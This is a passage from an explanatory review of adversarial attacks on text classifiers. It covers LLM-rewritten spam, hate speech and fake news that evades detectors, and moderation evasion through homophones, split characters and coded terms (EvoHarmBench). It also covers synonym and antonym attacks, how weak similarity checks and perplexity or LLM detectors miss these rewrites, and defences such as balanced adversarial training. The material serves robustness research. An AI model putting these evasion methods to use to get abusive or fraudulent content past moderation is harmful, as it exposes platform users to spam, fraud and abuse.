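|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam text messages | 51.5% | 25.3% | 63.5% | 74.0% |
| Second spam collection | 47.4% | 44.1% | 61.3% | 75.4% |
| Hateful tweets | 96.8% | 92.0% | 98.9% | 89.7% |
| Toxic comments | 75.0% | 75.0% | 86.0% | 60.0% |
| False political statements | 65.5% | 63.1% | 100% | 100% |

Many of Dynamic Deceptor's attacks succeeded before it received any feedback, so much of its gain over PromptAttack must come from asking an LLM what to change in each text. The attacker doesn't need to use the target model to rewrite the texts. When GPT-4o rewrote them and Llama classified them, Dynamic Deceptor succeeded on 48% to 93% of texts, depending on the dataset.

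### How many of these successes are real

If a rewrite removes the insult from a hateful tweet, the classifier's answer will change, and the new answer may be right. This seems to have happened in one of Sultana and colleagues' published examples. The original tweet insults someone and rates them from 1 to 10. The generated instructions were to remove any hateful or offensive language and make the tweet respectful, and the rewrite replaced the insult with "this person". In another example, the rewrite removed the swearing from an abusive comment and turned it into a stern complaint. In a third, a false statement that a congressman was "responsible for" a loan guarantee became a statement that he "supported" it, which is a different claim and could be true.

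Sultana and colleagues acknowledge several of these problems. They noticed that rewritten hate speech and toxic comments seemed less aggressive, and that some fake news rewrites took a shortcut by inserting fictional scenarios. Many of Static Deceptor's rewrites for Llama contained only fragments of the original, yet passed Llama's similarity check. This may explain why the simpler attack did better than the fuller one against Llama on spam.

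Other measures give more reason for doubt. For the hateful tweets that Llama rewrote, the average similarity score from the Universal Sentence Encoder was only 0.10, while Llama's own rating averaged 7.7 out of 10. Sultana and colleagues argue that the encoder is a poor judge of meaning. It gave a score of 0.82 to two sentences, one reporting a project's complete success and the other its complete failure, while GPT-4o rated the pair 1 out of 10. This example supports their criticism of the encoder, but it doesn't show that Llama's ratings are reliable. Sultana and colleagues inspected some rewrites themselves but report no systematic labelling by human readers.

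The spam results are more credible, because a message can change a lot and still be spam. In one successful attack, a "customer service announcement" became a polite note about billing changes that kept the request to call the same number, although the encoder similarity between the two was only 0.29. However, the rewrites often replaced links, phone numbers and email addresses with placeholders. An attacker would have to put the real ones back, which could get the message caught again. The 25% to 52% success rate on spam is a fairer estimate of GPT-4o's weakness than the 97% on hateful tweets.

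### The defences Sultana and colleagues tried

Their first defence flagged texts with high perplexity. With the threshold set to flag at most 1% of unedited texts, it missed 91% to 100% of Dynamic Deceptor's rewrites and 77% to 100% of Static Deceptor's. Measuring perplexity over short stretches of text did no better. A language model wrote these texts, so another language model assigns their words high probability, which keeps perplexity low.

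The second defence used an LLM to check whether a text contained subtle changes intended to manipulate a model. It missed at least 92% of the rewrites and wrongly flagged up to 32% of unedited texts. In 19 of the 20 combinations of model, dataset and attack, it flagged a larger share of the unedited texts than of the rewrites. The detector may have been reacting to unpleasant content, which the rewrites toned down.

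The third defence paraphrased each rewrite before classifying it. On GPT-4o, this restored the correct label for 22% to 40% of the successful attacks on spam, but only 1% to 8% of those on hateful tweets and toxic comments. Sultana and colleagues attribute the lower rates to LLMs' tendency to remove hatefulness when they paraphrase. The attack may also have already removed it, in which case no paraphrase could have restored the original label.

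### Changing the tone of a news article

Fake news gives a cleaner test of guided rewriting because a false story remains false whatever its tone. In *Robust Fake News Detection using Large Language Models under Adversarial Sentiment Attacks*, Tahmasebi, Müller-Budack and Ewerth (2026) had an LLM rewrite articles in a positive, negative or neutral tone without changing any facts. The attack was a single rewrite, with no feedback from the detector.

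They first rewrote real articles to be negative and fake ones to be positive. Their test sets contained 90 articles from PolitiFact, a political fact-checking site, and 1,584 from GossipCop, which covers celebrity news. They compared RoBERTa with SheepDog, a detector trained to ignore a publisher's writing style, and with two small LLMs not trained for the task. The table gives macro-F1 scores before and after the rewriting.

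| Detector | PolitiFact before | PolitiFact after | GossipCop before | GossipCop after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 81.3 | 59.8 | 74.1 | 58.0 |
| SheepDog | 89.9 | 78.4 | 77.1 | 70.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.7 | 67.7 | 54.4 | 50.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 58.4 | 53.3 | 46.8 | 41.4 |

Tahmasebi and colleagues conclude from the larger drops that the trained detectors are less robust. But SheepDog scored higher on the altered articles than either LLM did on the originals. Half the articles in each test set were fake, so guessing would score about 50, and a detector that starts near that level has little room to drop.

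Neutral rewrites caused Llama to miss the most fake articles. Of the 22 fake PolitiFact articles it had caught before rewriting, 10 passed as real after a neutral rewrite, compared with 4 after a positive one and 2 after a negative one. On GossipCop, 128 of the 267 fakes it had caught passed after a neutral rewrite, compared with 26 after a positive one and 34 after a negative one. Tahmasebi and colleagues suggest that models associate a neutral tone with legitimate news agencies. Not every detector makes this association. SheepDog made the opposite error on neutral GossipCop articles, recognising only 7% of the real ones as real.

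An expert compared 30 of the PolitiFact rewrites with the originals, ten for each tone. None of the neutral rewrites had changed a fact, while three of the negative ones had, mostly by altering quotations. The sample is small, but this check makes the neutral results more trustworthy than the Deceptor results on hate speech. As a remedy, Tahmasebi and colleagues rewrite every article in a neutral tone, both when training the detector and when using it. Their detector, a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, scored 87.8 on neutral PolitiFact articles, compared with 59.3 for the same model without fine-tuning.

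### Newer models, size and reasoning

No published study appears to have run a pure synonym attack on the leading LLMs of late 2025 or 2026. Tests on recent models use broader edits, such as the added rebuttals that reduced the accuracy of GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in *Whitewashing Hate, Smearing Harmless Content* (2026). *EvoHarmBench* (Jian, Cui and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to word substitution. It collected 5,002 posts that had slipped past moderation on Chinese platforms until users reported them.

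The researchers sorted the posts into 229 groups with similar content and tricks. For each group, an LLM developed a shared rewriting strategy and applied it to every post. Over 12 rounds, it checked which rewrites passed the moderator and revised the strategy. The tricks included replacing words with others that sound the same, splitting Chinese characters into their parts and using coded expressions. A rewrite counted as a success only if it passed the moderator and a separate LLM still recognised the harmful intent.

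GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each let through about 73% of the posts. GPT-5.5's rate ranged from 47% for abuse to 98% for gambling and fraud. Human reviewers found about one in six of the counted successes no longer harmful, but the automatic check more often made the opposite mistake, rejecting rewrites that people found harmful. The models' rates aren't comparable with the success rates above, because the attack started from posts that had already evaded one moderation system and Jian and colleagues did not restrict the count to posts that the model had first caught.

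Larger models did somewhat better in this test. The seven leading LLMs let through 80% on average and the small ones 91%. Size may not be the cause, because the two groups differ in their makers and training. Doubling the size of one small model, Qwen3, from 4 to 8 billion weights lowered the share it let through by only one percentage point. Fine-tuning on real moderation data lowered Qwen3-4B's share slightly, from 92.2% to 89.1%, and did not help the other two small models. Liang and colleagues' finding that fine-tuned models are robust may therefore not hold against attackers who can do more than swap synonyms.

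There is even less evidence on whether training a model to reason before it answers would help. *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026) tests nine reasoning models under pressure over several turns of conversation. Most kept to their answers better than ordinary LLMs did, but misleading suggestions worked on all of them. Resisting pressure in a conversation is a different skill from reading an altered document correctly, and nobody seems to have published a comparison of the same LLM classifier with and without reasoning under word substitution.

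## Whether the altered text still means the same to human readers

Synonym attacks rely on similarity constraints to keep a text's true label unchanged. Researchers who showed the edited texts to people found many of the reported successes doubtful.

### Four separate requirements

Researchers usually want an edited text to keep its meaning and true label, be grammatical, and show no signs of tampering. An edit can meet some of these requirements and fail others. For example, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, imagine a classifier that sorts passages into modern and Early Modern English. Changing "why" to "wherefore" keeps the meaning but can change the true label. The table shows this case, their altered line from a Shakespeare sonnet, and three invented edits to a film review.

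| Edit | Labels | Same meaning | Same label | Correct grammar | Looks untouched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "why" → "wherefore" | modern / Early Modern | yes | no | yes | no |
| "Shall I compare thee" → "Am I gonna compare thee" | verse / prose | yes | yes | yes | no |
| "The plot is dull" → "The acting is dull" | positive / negative | no | yes | yes | yes |
| "The plot is dull" → "The plot are dull" | positive / negative | yes | yes | no | yes |
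| "The plot is dull" → "The plot is clever" | positive / negative | no | no | yes | yes |

The definition of a meaning-preserving attack includes only the label. Whether the other three requirements matter depends on who will read the text.

### What people made of two synonym attacks

Morris and colleagues tested whether edits made by TextFooler and by the genetic attack of Alzantot and colleagues preserved meaning. For each combination of attack and review dataset, they showed 100 successful edits to ten paid online workers each. The workers saw the original and edited texts side by side, with the differences highlighted, and rated their agreement that the changes preserved the original meaning from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). TextFooler averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack 2.70, both below the average of 4 that Morris and colleagues set as the pass mark.

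Human raters' judgments depend on how the question is worded. Earlier studies often asked only how similar two texts were, and people tend to call sentences similar if they share most of their words. TextFooler changed "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". The full sentence kept most of its words but no longer expressed praise.

Morris and colleagues checked grammar with LanguageTool, an open-source program. It found more errors in the edited text than in the original for 50% of TextFooler's edits and 32% of the genetic attack's. Some were errors that people seldom make, such as "a" before a plural, as in "a grates, lanky flick". LanguageTool found 20 of these in the original texts and 294 in the edited versions.

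In a separate task, workers saw a mix of original film-review sentences and sentences edited by TextFooler, and guessed which ones a computer had altered. They were right 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. They suspected 57% of the edited sentences but also 19% of the originals.

### Success rates under stricter constraints

Morris and colleagues then built a stricter version of TextFooler with the same search method. They asked people whether replacing one word with another would generally preserve a sentence's meaning, and used the answers to set a minimum cosine similarity of 0.9 between the two words. To set the minimum similarity for whole texts, they had people rate edits at five levels from 0.95 to 0.99. On average, people agreed that the edits at 0.98 preserved the meaning. The new attack also rejected any edit in which LanguageTool found a new error.

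| Texts | Meaning rating, original attack | Meaning rating, stricter attack | Success rate, original attack | Success rate, stricter attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole film reviews | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp reviews | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| Film-review sentences | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |

On two other datasets, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, success fell from about 95% to 7% on one and 15% on the other. Across all five datasets, it fell by between 71 and 88 percentage points.

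The word threshold had the largest effect. Without it, the success rate on the three review datasets rose again to between 53% and 87%. Removing only the sentence threshold brought the rate to between 23% and 45%, and removing only the grammar check changed it by about one point.

The comparison also shows that TextFooler had a higher success rate than genetic search in earlier published tests because its constraints were looser. When both used TextFooler's constraints, genetic search succeeded on 95.0% of film-review sentences and TextFooler's greedy search on 91.1%. Under the stricter constraints, the rates were 12.0% and 10.6%, and genetic search needed 4,432 queries per text, compared with 27 for greedy search.

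A strict threshold rejects good edits along with bad ones, so the 5% to 14% success rate on reviews probably understates how many texts a careful attacker could get misclassified. Some of the remaining successes are plainly classifier errors. Changing "skip the film" to "skip the films" changed BERT's prediction from negative to positive.

However, Chiang and Lee (2022) noticed in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* that the stricter attack often just changes the form of a verb, which the grammar checker, LanguageTool, tends to miss. When they deliberately put an average of 4.37 verbs per news item into the wrong form, LanguageTool reported only 0.97 errors, so some of the edits that passed the grammar check must have been ungrammatical.

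### How often the label survives

An edit can change a text's meaning without changing its correct label, so a low meaning rating does not show that an attack failed. Asthana, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *TCAB*, asked people about the label directly. They ran twelve attacks, some replacing words and others altering characters, against BERT and two similar models on six datasets, producing 1,504,607 edited texts that changed a model's answer. People judged 5,581 of these, about one in 270.

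Five workers rated each text's sentiment or toxicity from 1 to 5. Asthana and colleagues generally counted the label as preserved if the median rating was on the correct side of 3. This was true of 51% of the sentiment texts and 81% of the abusive ones. In one of the failures, an attack had changed "the acting is amateurish" to "the acting is enthusiastic", and the classifier correctly switched from negative to positive.

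Abusive comments probably keep their meaning better than reviews do, because the replacement for an insult is often another insult. TextFooler changed "moron" to "cretin" in a comment that also contained other abuse. The sentiment of a review can depend on a single word, so a substitution can reverse it, as when BAE changed "dissatisfied with the movie" to "satisfied with the movie".

The workers rated only edited texts, so it is unclear how often they would have disagreed with the original labels without the edits. In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) tested both original texts and texts edited by one of nine word-replacement attacks. They asked 378 people to label a selection from over 3,000 of these texts, each up to 50 words long, as positive or negative. The participants gave the expected label to 88.8% of the original texts but only 71.9%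 of the edited ones, so the edits account for about 17 percentage points of the disagreement. The 71.9% is close to the 70% from Guo and colleagues' volunteers.

Results varied widely across the nine attacks. People gave the expected label to 85.9% of TextFooler's edited texts, 74.8% of PWWS's and 71.1% of BERT-Attack's, but only 55.4% of BAE's and CLARE's, not much better than the 50% expected from random guessing. CLARE's result weakens the case that its fluent edits expose real classifier errors, at least on reviews, because a fluent replacement may change the meaning. A change of meaning is less likely to change the label when texts are classified by news topic.

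TextFooler did much worse in TCAB, where the label survived in 43% of its short film-review texts and 41% of its whole reviews. Differences in the questions put to readers may explain part of the gap. In TCAB, a reader who finds a text muddled can give it a 3, which counts against the attack. Dyrmishi and colleagues' participants had to choose one of two labels, so those who found a text muddled would guess correctly about half the time. The sentiment of many texts counted as failures in TCAB's 51% figure may therefore have become unclear rather than reversed.

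*PromptRobust* (2023) reports a better result. Five volunteers compared 100 edited prompts with the originals and found at least 85% acceptable for each kind of edit they checked. But the prompts were instructions to a language model, not documents for it to classify, and the researchers had tuned each word-level attack to preserve the meaning.

### What this does to published success rates

The rate of genuine successes is an attack's success rate multiplied by the share of edited texts that kept their true label. TCAB gives both numbers for TextFooler, averaged over the three models, and the last column shows their product.

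| Texts | Classifier's answer changed | Label preserved, according to people | Genuine successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short film-review texts | 94% | 43% | 40% |
| Whole film reviews | 51% | 41% | 21% |
| Tweets about climate change | 92% | 54% | 50% |
| Abusive Wikipedia comments | 82% | 74% | 61% |
| Abusive tweets | 83% | 82% | 68% |
| Abusive comments on news sites | 98% | 80% | 78% |

These are rough estimates, because people judged at most about 90 texts for each row. They may also be too low for a patient attacker. TextFooler stops at the first edit that changes the classifier's answer, but an attacker who checked each edit could reject a bad one and keep searching.

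The correction is large for sentiment, the task behind many of the best-known results, and much smaller for abuse. It also affects comparisons between attacks, since an attack that doesn't preserve meaning has more ways to change the classifier's output. Asthana and colleagues acknowledge that many of the attacks in their collection are "arguably not entirely successful". Researchers still use the older attacks as if they preserved meaning. *Breaking the Reviewer* (2025), which tests language models that review scientific papers, uses TextFooler and BERT-Attack and describes both as maintaining semantic similarity.

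### Why the automatic checks let bad edits through

Many candidate words are unsuitable because they are synonyms for a different sense of the original word. Chiang and Lee used WordNet to check 26,600 word substitutions that PWWS had made in news items. They found that 20.2% of the replacements were synonyms of the original word in the sense it had in its sentence, while 75.4% were synonyms in some other sense. For example, WordNet lists "urge" as a synonym of "recommend", which works for a travel agent's advice but not for "I highly recommend it" in a film review.

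Other sources of candidates did worse by this test. Of a word's 30 nearest neighbours in the counter-fitted embeddings, an average of 0.22 were synonyms in the right sense and 1.01 were synonyms in a wrong one. About 27 were not listed in WordNet as synonyms, antonyms or other forms of the original word. Chiang and Lee regard these as mostly invalid, but did not ask people to judge them. WordNet omits some acceptable substitutes, and the software that identified each word's sense makes mistakes, so the true share of usable candidates is probably somewhat higher.

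The constraints are supposed to remove the bad candidates. An attack that uses a similarity model S with a threshold ε counts an edited text x′ as a success if

f(x′) ≠ f(x) and S(x, x′) ≥ ε

If S gives too high a score to a text whose meaning has changed, the attack may count a correct answer from the classifier f as an error. Morris (2020) calls such a text a second-order adversarial example in *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples*. In one case, the target model had to decide whether a sentence followed from "Two bearded men sit side by side." The sentence "Two men are sitting down" became "Two women are standing down", and the Universal Sentence Encoder still gave the pair a similarity of 0.93. The model correctly changed its answer from "follows" to "contradicts", but an attack using the encoder would have recorded this as an error.

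Morris produced such cases deliberately, by attacking the similarity model instead of the classifier. His program replaced at least three words in each text with antonyms from WordNet, used GPT-2 to reject antonyms that were implausible in context, and searched for versions that the similarity model still rated as similar enough to the original. In a film review, it changed "please" to "displease", "love" to "hate" and "young" to "old", and the similarity score was still 0.92.

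Chiang and Lee found the same weakness when they tested the words that TextFooler actually replaces. Antonyms in those positions got about the same Universal Sentence Encoder scores as synonyms. Even random common words usually left the score above roughly 0.80, and attacks often set the minimum score at around 0.85 or lower. Sentences that share most of their words get similar embeddings, and most sentence encoders aren't trained to tell such sentences apart.

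Comparing the embeddings of the two words works better against antonyms, because counter-fitting moves antonyms' embeddings apart. Chiang and Lee scored this check at 0.98 for separating right-sense synonyms from antonyms, but only 0.63 for separating them from wrong-sense synonyms, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. BAE has no such check, which may be why so many of its edits reverse the sentiment.

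Morris found that, at any given threshold, ordinary synonym attacks on the classifier succeeded over twice as often as antonym attacks on the similarity model. He suggests that most published successes may therefore be genuine, but the comparison cannot establish this. Many words have no antonym in WordNet, and his attack had to find at least three antonyms that fitted, though one can be enough to reverse a review. The comparison also left out changes of meaning that involve no antonyms, such as a synonym used in the wrong sense.

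Morris also tested BERTScore, a newer similarity model that compares two texts token by token using BERT's embeddings. It was better than the Universal Sentence Encoder at recognising paraphrases among sentences with nearly the same words, but worse as a constraint on attacks in all nine tests.

### Language models as judges

More recent studies often ask a large language model whether the edited text keeps its original meaning. Guo and colleagues had GPT-4o score edits made to fool BERT, separately for preserved meaning and fluency. On four datasets, edits from HQA-Attack, an earlier label-only attack, scored between 62% and 93% for meaning but only between 13% and 50% for fluency. Guo and colleagues' own attack scored higher on both.

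*Turning Bias into Bugs* (2026) studies changes of style that raise the grades language models give a text. The researchers told the rewriting model not to alter the meaning, but GPT-5 still rated some kinds of change lower than others for preserving it. On a scale from −1 to 1, conversion to a bulleted list scored 1.000, changes in sentiment 0.887 and changes that played on authority 0.717. The order is plausible, but the scores do not show how many of the edited texts a human reader would reject.

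When a language model is the judge, its mistakes can raise or lower the success rate. Llama was too lenient in Sultana and colleagues' tests, while the judge in EvoHarmBench was more often too strict. No human study as large as Dyrmishi and colleagues' appears to have tested rewrites produced by language models.

### What an attacker needs

Someone who only wants to get past a filter may not care whether the altered text is grammatical or keeps its exact meaning. Morris and colleagues give the example of a person distributing an illegal PDF. The people who download it know that the uploader has altered the text, and don't mind as long as they can still understand it. A spammer needs to preserve the offer and the link, but can tolerate clumsy sentences.

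Other attackers have to convince a reader. Dyrmishi and colleagues cite a fake-news story edited to include invented names such as "Donald Hobo", which might pass a detector but would persuade hardly anyone. Their participants suspected that a computer had altered 60.3% of the edited texts, compared with 21.4% of the originals. They suspected 86.8% of the edited texts they rated least clear and 25.5% of those they rated clearest.

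Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that grammar errors did not arouse suspicion, but they may have misread their data. The questionnaire asked whether each text respected the rules of grammar. If "yes" and "no" in their results are answers to that question, participants suspected 73.0% of the edited texts they considered ungrammatical and 44.6% of those they considered grammatical. This reading would also explain why people seemed to find fewer errors in heavily edited texts, even though a grammar checker found more.

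An attacker can ignore grammar, whether the text looks suspicious, and much of the original meaning if the intended reader will tolerate the result, but the text must still fit its original label. For attempts to evade moderation, TextFooler's genuine success rate of 61% to 78% on abusive texts is therefore a better guide than the 5% to 14% that Morris and colleagues found on reviews under strict constraints.

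## Replacing words with antonyms

An attacker can replace words with antonyms to reverse a text's meaning on purpose, whereas a synonym attack fails if a replacement does this. The antonym attack succeeds if the classifier doesn't change its answer to match the new meaning.

### Fooling the classifier or falsifying the document

Suppose a classifier sorts a bank's letters into approvals and rejections. One letter reads "the loan was approved", and an attacker changes "approved" to "rejected". The true label changes from approval to rejection.

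If the classifier still labels the edited letter "approved", the edit is a meaning-changing attack, and anyone who reads the letter can see that the label is wrong. If the classifier labels it "rejected", that label is correct for the edited text, so the letter is not an adversarial example under Chen and colleagues' definition. The resulting record is still false, because the bank approved the loan. This is falsification, and it would also mislead a human clerk.

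When an attack changes a letter's meaning, a more accurate classifier records more errors. Suppose an attacker replaces words with antonyms in 1,000 approval letters so that they read as rejections. A classifier that detects the change in 900 of them records 900 false rejections, because the bank approved those applications. A better classifier that detects it in 990 records 990 false rejections. The letters they misread, 100 and 10 respectively, are scored as correct because the answer matches the bank's decision.

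The edited letter may be identical to a genuine rejection, so no classifier can detect the falsification from the text alone. Detecting it requires outside information, such as the bank's copy or a way to verify that the letter hasn't changed since the bank sent it.

Some of the doubtful successes of synonym attacks were falsifications in this sense. For example, BAE falsified a review by changing "dissatisfied" to "satisfied", but this did not fool the classifier.

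### Early tests on inference and dialogue

*Breaking NLI Systems with Sentences that Require Simple Lexical Inferences* (Glockner, Shwartz and Goldberg, 2018) tested whether neural networks could tell synonyms from opposites. The task was natural language inference, in which a model labels a pair of sentences as entailment if the second (the hypothesis) follows from the first (the premise), contradiction if it contradicts the first, and neutral otherwise.

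Glockner and colleagues took premises from the models' training data, a collection of sentence pairs called SNLI, and made each hypothesis by replacing one word or short phrase in the premise. Every replacement word also appeared in the training data, and three paid workers checked each pair. The final test contained 8,193 pairs, on which they estimated human accuracy at 94.1%. The table gives the accuracy of three models on the test's two lists of antonyms combined.

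| Model | Standard SNLI test | Synonym pairs | Antonym pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposable Attention | 84.7% | 97.5% | 46.7% |
| Residual-Stacked-Encoder | 86.0% | 86.1% | 61.9% |
| ESIM | 87.9% | 99.7% | 72.0% |

Glockner and colleagues suggest that the models answered "entailment" because the two sentences shared most of their words, which gives the right answer for synonyms and the wrong one for antonyms. The high scores on synonyms therefore do not show that the models knew the synonyms. A simple program that looked up the two words in WordNet got about 95% of the antonym pairs right.

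In *Adversarial Over-Sensitivity and Over-Stability Strategies for Dialogue Models*, Niu and Bansal (2018) tested two systems that generate replies to technical-support questions about the Ubuntu operating system. They negated the first verb in each message, or replaced a verb, adjective or adverb with its antonym, for example changing "install" to "uninstall". They measured how well the technical verbs and nouns in the system's reply matched those in the real reply to the original message. A system sensitive to the change in meaning should have scored lower, because the original reply no longer fitted.

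Neither negation nor antonyms changed either system's scores by a statistically significant amount. One system's score for technical verbs was 5.94 on the original messages, 6.06 on the negated ones and 5.85 on those with antonyms. These scores are low, but the score fell further, to 4.25, when Niu and Bansal had another model paraphrase the messages.

The system's replies changed somewhat, but not in response to the new meaning. On a similarity scale where 1 means no change, its replies scored 0.69 against the originals after a negation and 0.66 after an antonym. Swapping neighbouring words, which should have made no difference, gave 0.71, so reversing the meaning changed the replies only about as much.

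### One antonym per text

Chen and colleagues automated antonym replacement to attack BERT and RoBERTa. Their attack ranks words by their importance to the classifier's answer, as TextFooler does, and replaces one word with a WordNet antonym of the same part of speech. It may change only one word, since a second antonym could cancel the first. For comparison, they ran a synonym attack that could replace any number of words.

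They chose two tasks that compare a pair of texts, because replacing a word in one text with its antonym is likely to change how the two are related. The first was inference, on the MNLI dataset. They left out neutral pairs, which would often stay neutral after the edit. The second was spotting duplicate questions from Quora. They attacked only duplicates, since an antonym is unlikely to turn two different questions into the same one.

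On inference, the antonym attack succeeded against 57.5% of texts for BERT and 55.9% for RoBERTa. On duplicate questions, it succeeded against 44.9% and 40.5%. The synonym attack succeeded less often in every case, at between 19% and 37%. The higher rates do not mean that the antonym attack is stronger, because a synonym attack has to change the classifier's answer, while an antonym attack succeeds if the answer stays the same.

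Chen and colleagues also tried to attack toxicity detection by adding or removing toxic words. They report that adding toxic words succeeded almost 100% of the time, but give no detailed results. If that figure is right, the classifier almost always kept labeling comments harmless after the attacker had made them abusive.

### When an antonym leaves the label alone

The attack succeeds when the classifier's answer doesn't change, so a correct answer can count as a failure of the classifier. Chen and colleagues give the example of the premise "the weather is great, we should go out and have fun" and the hypothesis "we should have some outdoor activities". Changing "great" to "bad" makes the premise odd, but its second half still entails the hypothesis, so a classifier that keeps answering "entailment" is right.

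The same thing happens whenever the label does not depend on the reversed word. News items about rising and falling share prices both belong under business. If changing "rising" to "falling" made the classifier choose another topic, the edit would count as a meaning-preserving attack in the terminology used here, because the true label is still "business", even though the article would now report the opposite.

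Adding a negation doesn't always reverse the correct answer either. *Test It Before You Trust It* (Racharak, Ragkhitwetsagul and colleagues, 2025) proposes a test in which negation should reverse or suitably adjust an LLM's answer. In its example, the question of whether it would be "common" to find a penguin in Miami becomes whether it would be "not uncommon". The two negatives roughly cancel, so a model that gives the same answer to both questions has probably understood them. If only the opposite answer counted as correct, that model would be marked wrong.

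Chen and colleagues acknowledge that some of their edits may not change the true label. They found that antonyms changed the meaning "most of the time", but give no figure and report no systematic check by human readers. Their success rates are therefore probably somewhat too high. An alternative is to write each edit individually. *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Neural NLP Models* (2023) cites work by Kaushik and colleagues, who edited test examples just enough to change their labels. Such edits are more reliable but harder to produce in large numbers.

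### How training against synonyms can backfire

One way to defend a classifier against synonym attacks is to train it to give the same answer when words are replaced with synonyms. Chen and colleagues used SAFER, a 2020 method that makes random synonym replacements throughout training and keeps the original labels. For BERT on inference, this cut the synonym attack's success rate from 36.6% to 10.6% but raised the antonym attack's from 57.5% to 63.3%. For RoBERTa, the synonym rate fell from 30.9% to 10.0%, while the antonym rate rose from 55.9% to 67.2%.

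The problem was hard to detect from accuracy on normal texts. BERT's accuracy fell only from 84.0% to 83.8%, and RoBERTa's fell by about 1.6 percentage points. A developer who tested the new model only on normal texts and synonym attacks would have seen a large improvement.

Chen and colleagues explain the trade-off by a mismatch between distance in the model's representation and distance in meaning. Let d be the distance between the numbers the model computes for two texts. Call the original text x, a version with synonyms x_s and a version with an antonym x_a. The mismatch arises when

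O(x_s) = O(x) and O(x_a) ≠ O(x), but d(x, x_s) > d(x, x_a)

The antonym version, x_a, has a different true label from the original, but the model represents it as closer to the original than the synonym version, x_s, is. Training the model to give the same answer for inputs as far from the original as x_s can therefore make it wrongly give that answer for x_a too.

An inference example shows how little an antonym may affect the model. The premise is about employers who are still driving, and the hypothesis begins "Employers have continued to operate motor vehicles". Changing "continued" to the supposed synonym "incessant" in the hypothesis and "employers" to "employer" in the premise switched BERT's answer from "entailment" to "neutral". In a separate attack, changing "Employers" to "employee" in the hypothesis left the answer at "entailment", with a probability of 99.5%, although a statement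 about employers does not settle what employees do.

Glockner and colleagues' results support the idea that the closeness of word embeddings is part of the problem. One of their models, Decomposable Attention, kept its embeddings fixed during training. Its accuracy on contradictions was 46.2% when the original word and its replacement had a cosine similarity between 0.5 and 0.6, but only 20.2% when the similarity was above 0.9. Most of these pairs weren't strict antonyms, though, since the test also contrasted countries, numbers and drinks.

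Chen and colleagues' choice of synonyms may also have contributed to the trade-off. They used a word's nearest neighbours in GloVe, with a minimum cosine similarity of 0.8, and GloVe puts some words close to their antonyms. Unless they filtered those out, SAFER would sometimes have trained the model to give the same answer when a word was replaced with its antonym.

The idea of a trade-off comes from work on images. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) found that image classifiers trained to ignore all changes below a certain size became more vulnerable to changes that altered the true label.

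### Balanced adversarial training

A model can learn to treat particular opposites as different if it is trained on enough examples. In Glockner and colleagues' test, ESIM got only 40.2% of contradictions right when no contradiction in the training data contained the same pair of opposites, but 98.5% when at least 100 did.

Niu and Bansal had already tried training dialogue systems on reversed messages. Let t be the correct reply to the original message s, and let a be the message after a negation or antonym. They added the penalty

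max(0, 0.1 + log P(t | a) − log P(t | s))

The training penalty disappears once the old reply is sufficiently less likely after the altered message than after the original. With this training, the first system's score for technical verbs on negated messages fell from 6.06 to 5.01, as intended. Its score on ordinary messages rose slightly, from 5.94 to 6.07.

Chen and colleagues' method, balanced adversarial training, uses both kinds of edit together. For each training text, it creates one version with synonyms and one with an antonym. It then adds a penalty to the usual training objective. In the variant that generally worked better against antonyms, the penalty is

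λ × max(0, d(x, x_s) + m − d(x, x_a))

λ sets the weight of the penalty, and m is a margin. The penalty is zero only when the antonym version is farther from the original than the synonym version by at least m. If the synonym version is at distance 0.3, the antonym version is at 0.1, and m is 1, the penalty before weighting is 0.3 + 1 − 0.1 = 1.2. If training moves the versions to distances of 0.1 and 0.8, the penalty falls to 0.3. Chen and colleagues set m to 1 and used a distance that ranges from 0 to 1, so the penalty keeps pushing the two versions apart until the synonym version is at distance 0 and the antonym version is at distance 1.

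The table compares this variant with ordinary training, SAFER and conventional adversarial training based on A2T, the gradient-based synonym attack. Each cell gives the antonym attack's success rate first and the synonym attack's second.

| Task and model | Ordinary | A2T | SAFER | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference, BERT | 57.5% / 36.6% | 56.5% / 21.7% | 63.3% / 10.6% | 34.3% / 25.7% |
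| Inference, RoBERTa | 55.9% / 30.9% | 56.8% / 19.8% | 67.2% / 10.0% | 33.0% / 27.5% |
| Duplicate questions, BERT | 44.9% / 21.2% | 36.3% / 14.7% | 50.1% / 4.8% | 16.2% / 15.7% |
| Duplicate questions, RoBERTa | 40.5% / 18.9% | 42.4% / 13.0% | 46.1% / 4.9% | 13.0% / 16.9% |

Balanced training lowered both rates compared with ordinary training and left accuracy on normal texts almost unchanged. However, synonym attacks succeeded much more often after balanced training than after SAFER, and for RoBERTa their success rate barely fell compared with ordinary training. An operator who worries mainly about synonym attacks would still do better with SAFER.

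The table also shows that the trade-off is less general than Chen and colleagues suggest, because synonym training does not always make models more vulnerable to antonyms. SAFER increased the antonym attack's success rate in all four cases, but A2T changed it by no more than two percentage points in three cases and reduced it by almost nine in the fourth. When the attack added or removed a negation such as "can't" instead of substituting an antonym, SAFER made the model more vulnerable on duplicate questions but had no significant effect on inference.

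Balanced training pushes every antonym version away from the original, even when the true label has not changed, as in the weather example. This could teach a model to change its answer when it should not. The antonyms in training and in the attack both came from WordNet, so the results do not show how well the model would handle antonyms that WordNet lacks.

For images, *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (2023) reported that no method had yet improved robustness to edits that change the true label without reducing robustness to edits that preserve it. Label-changing edits are easier to find for text because a program can look up candidate antonyms in a dictionary, whereas a person usually has to look at an altered image to tell whether its true label has changed.

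### Whether current models take account of "not"

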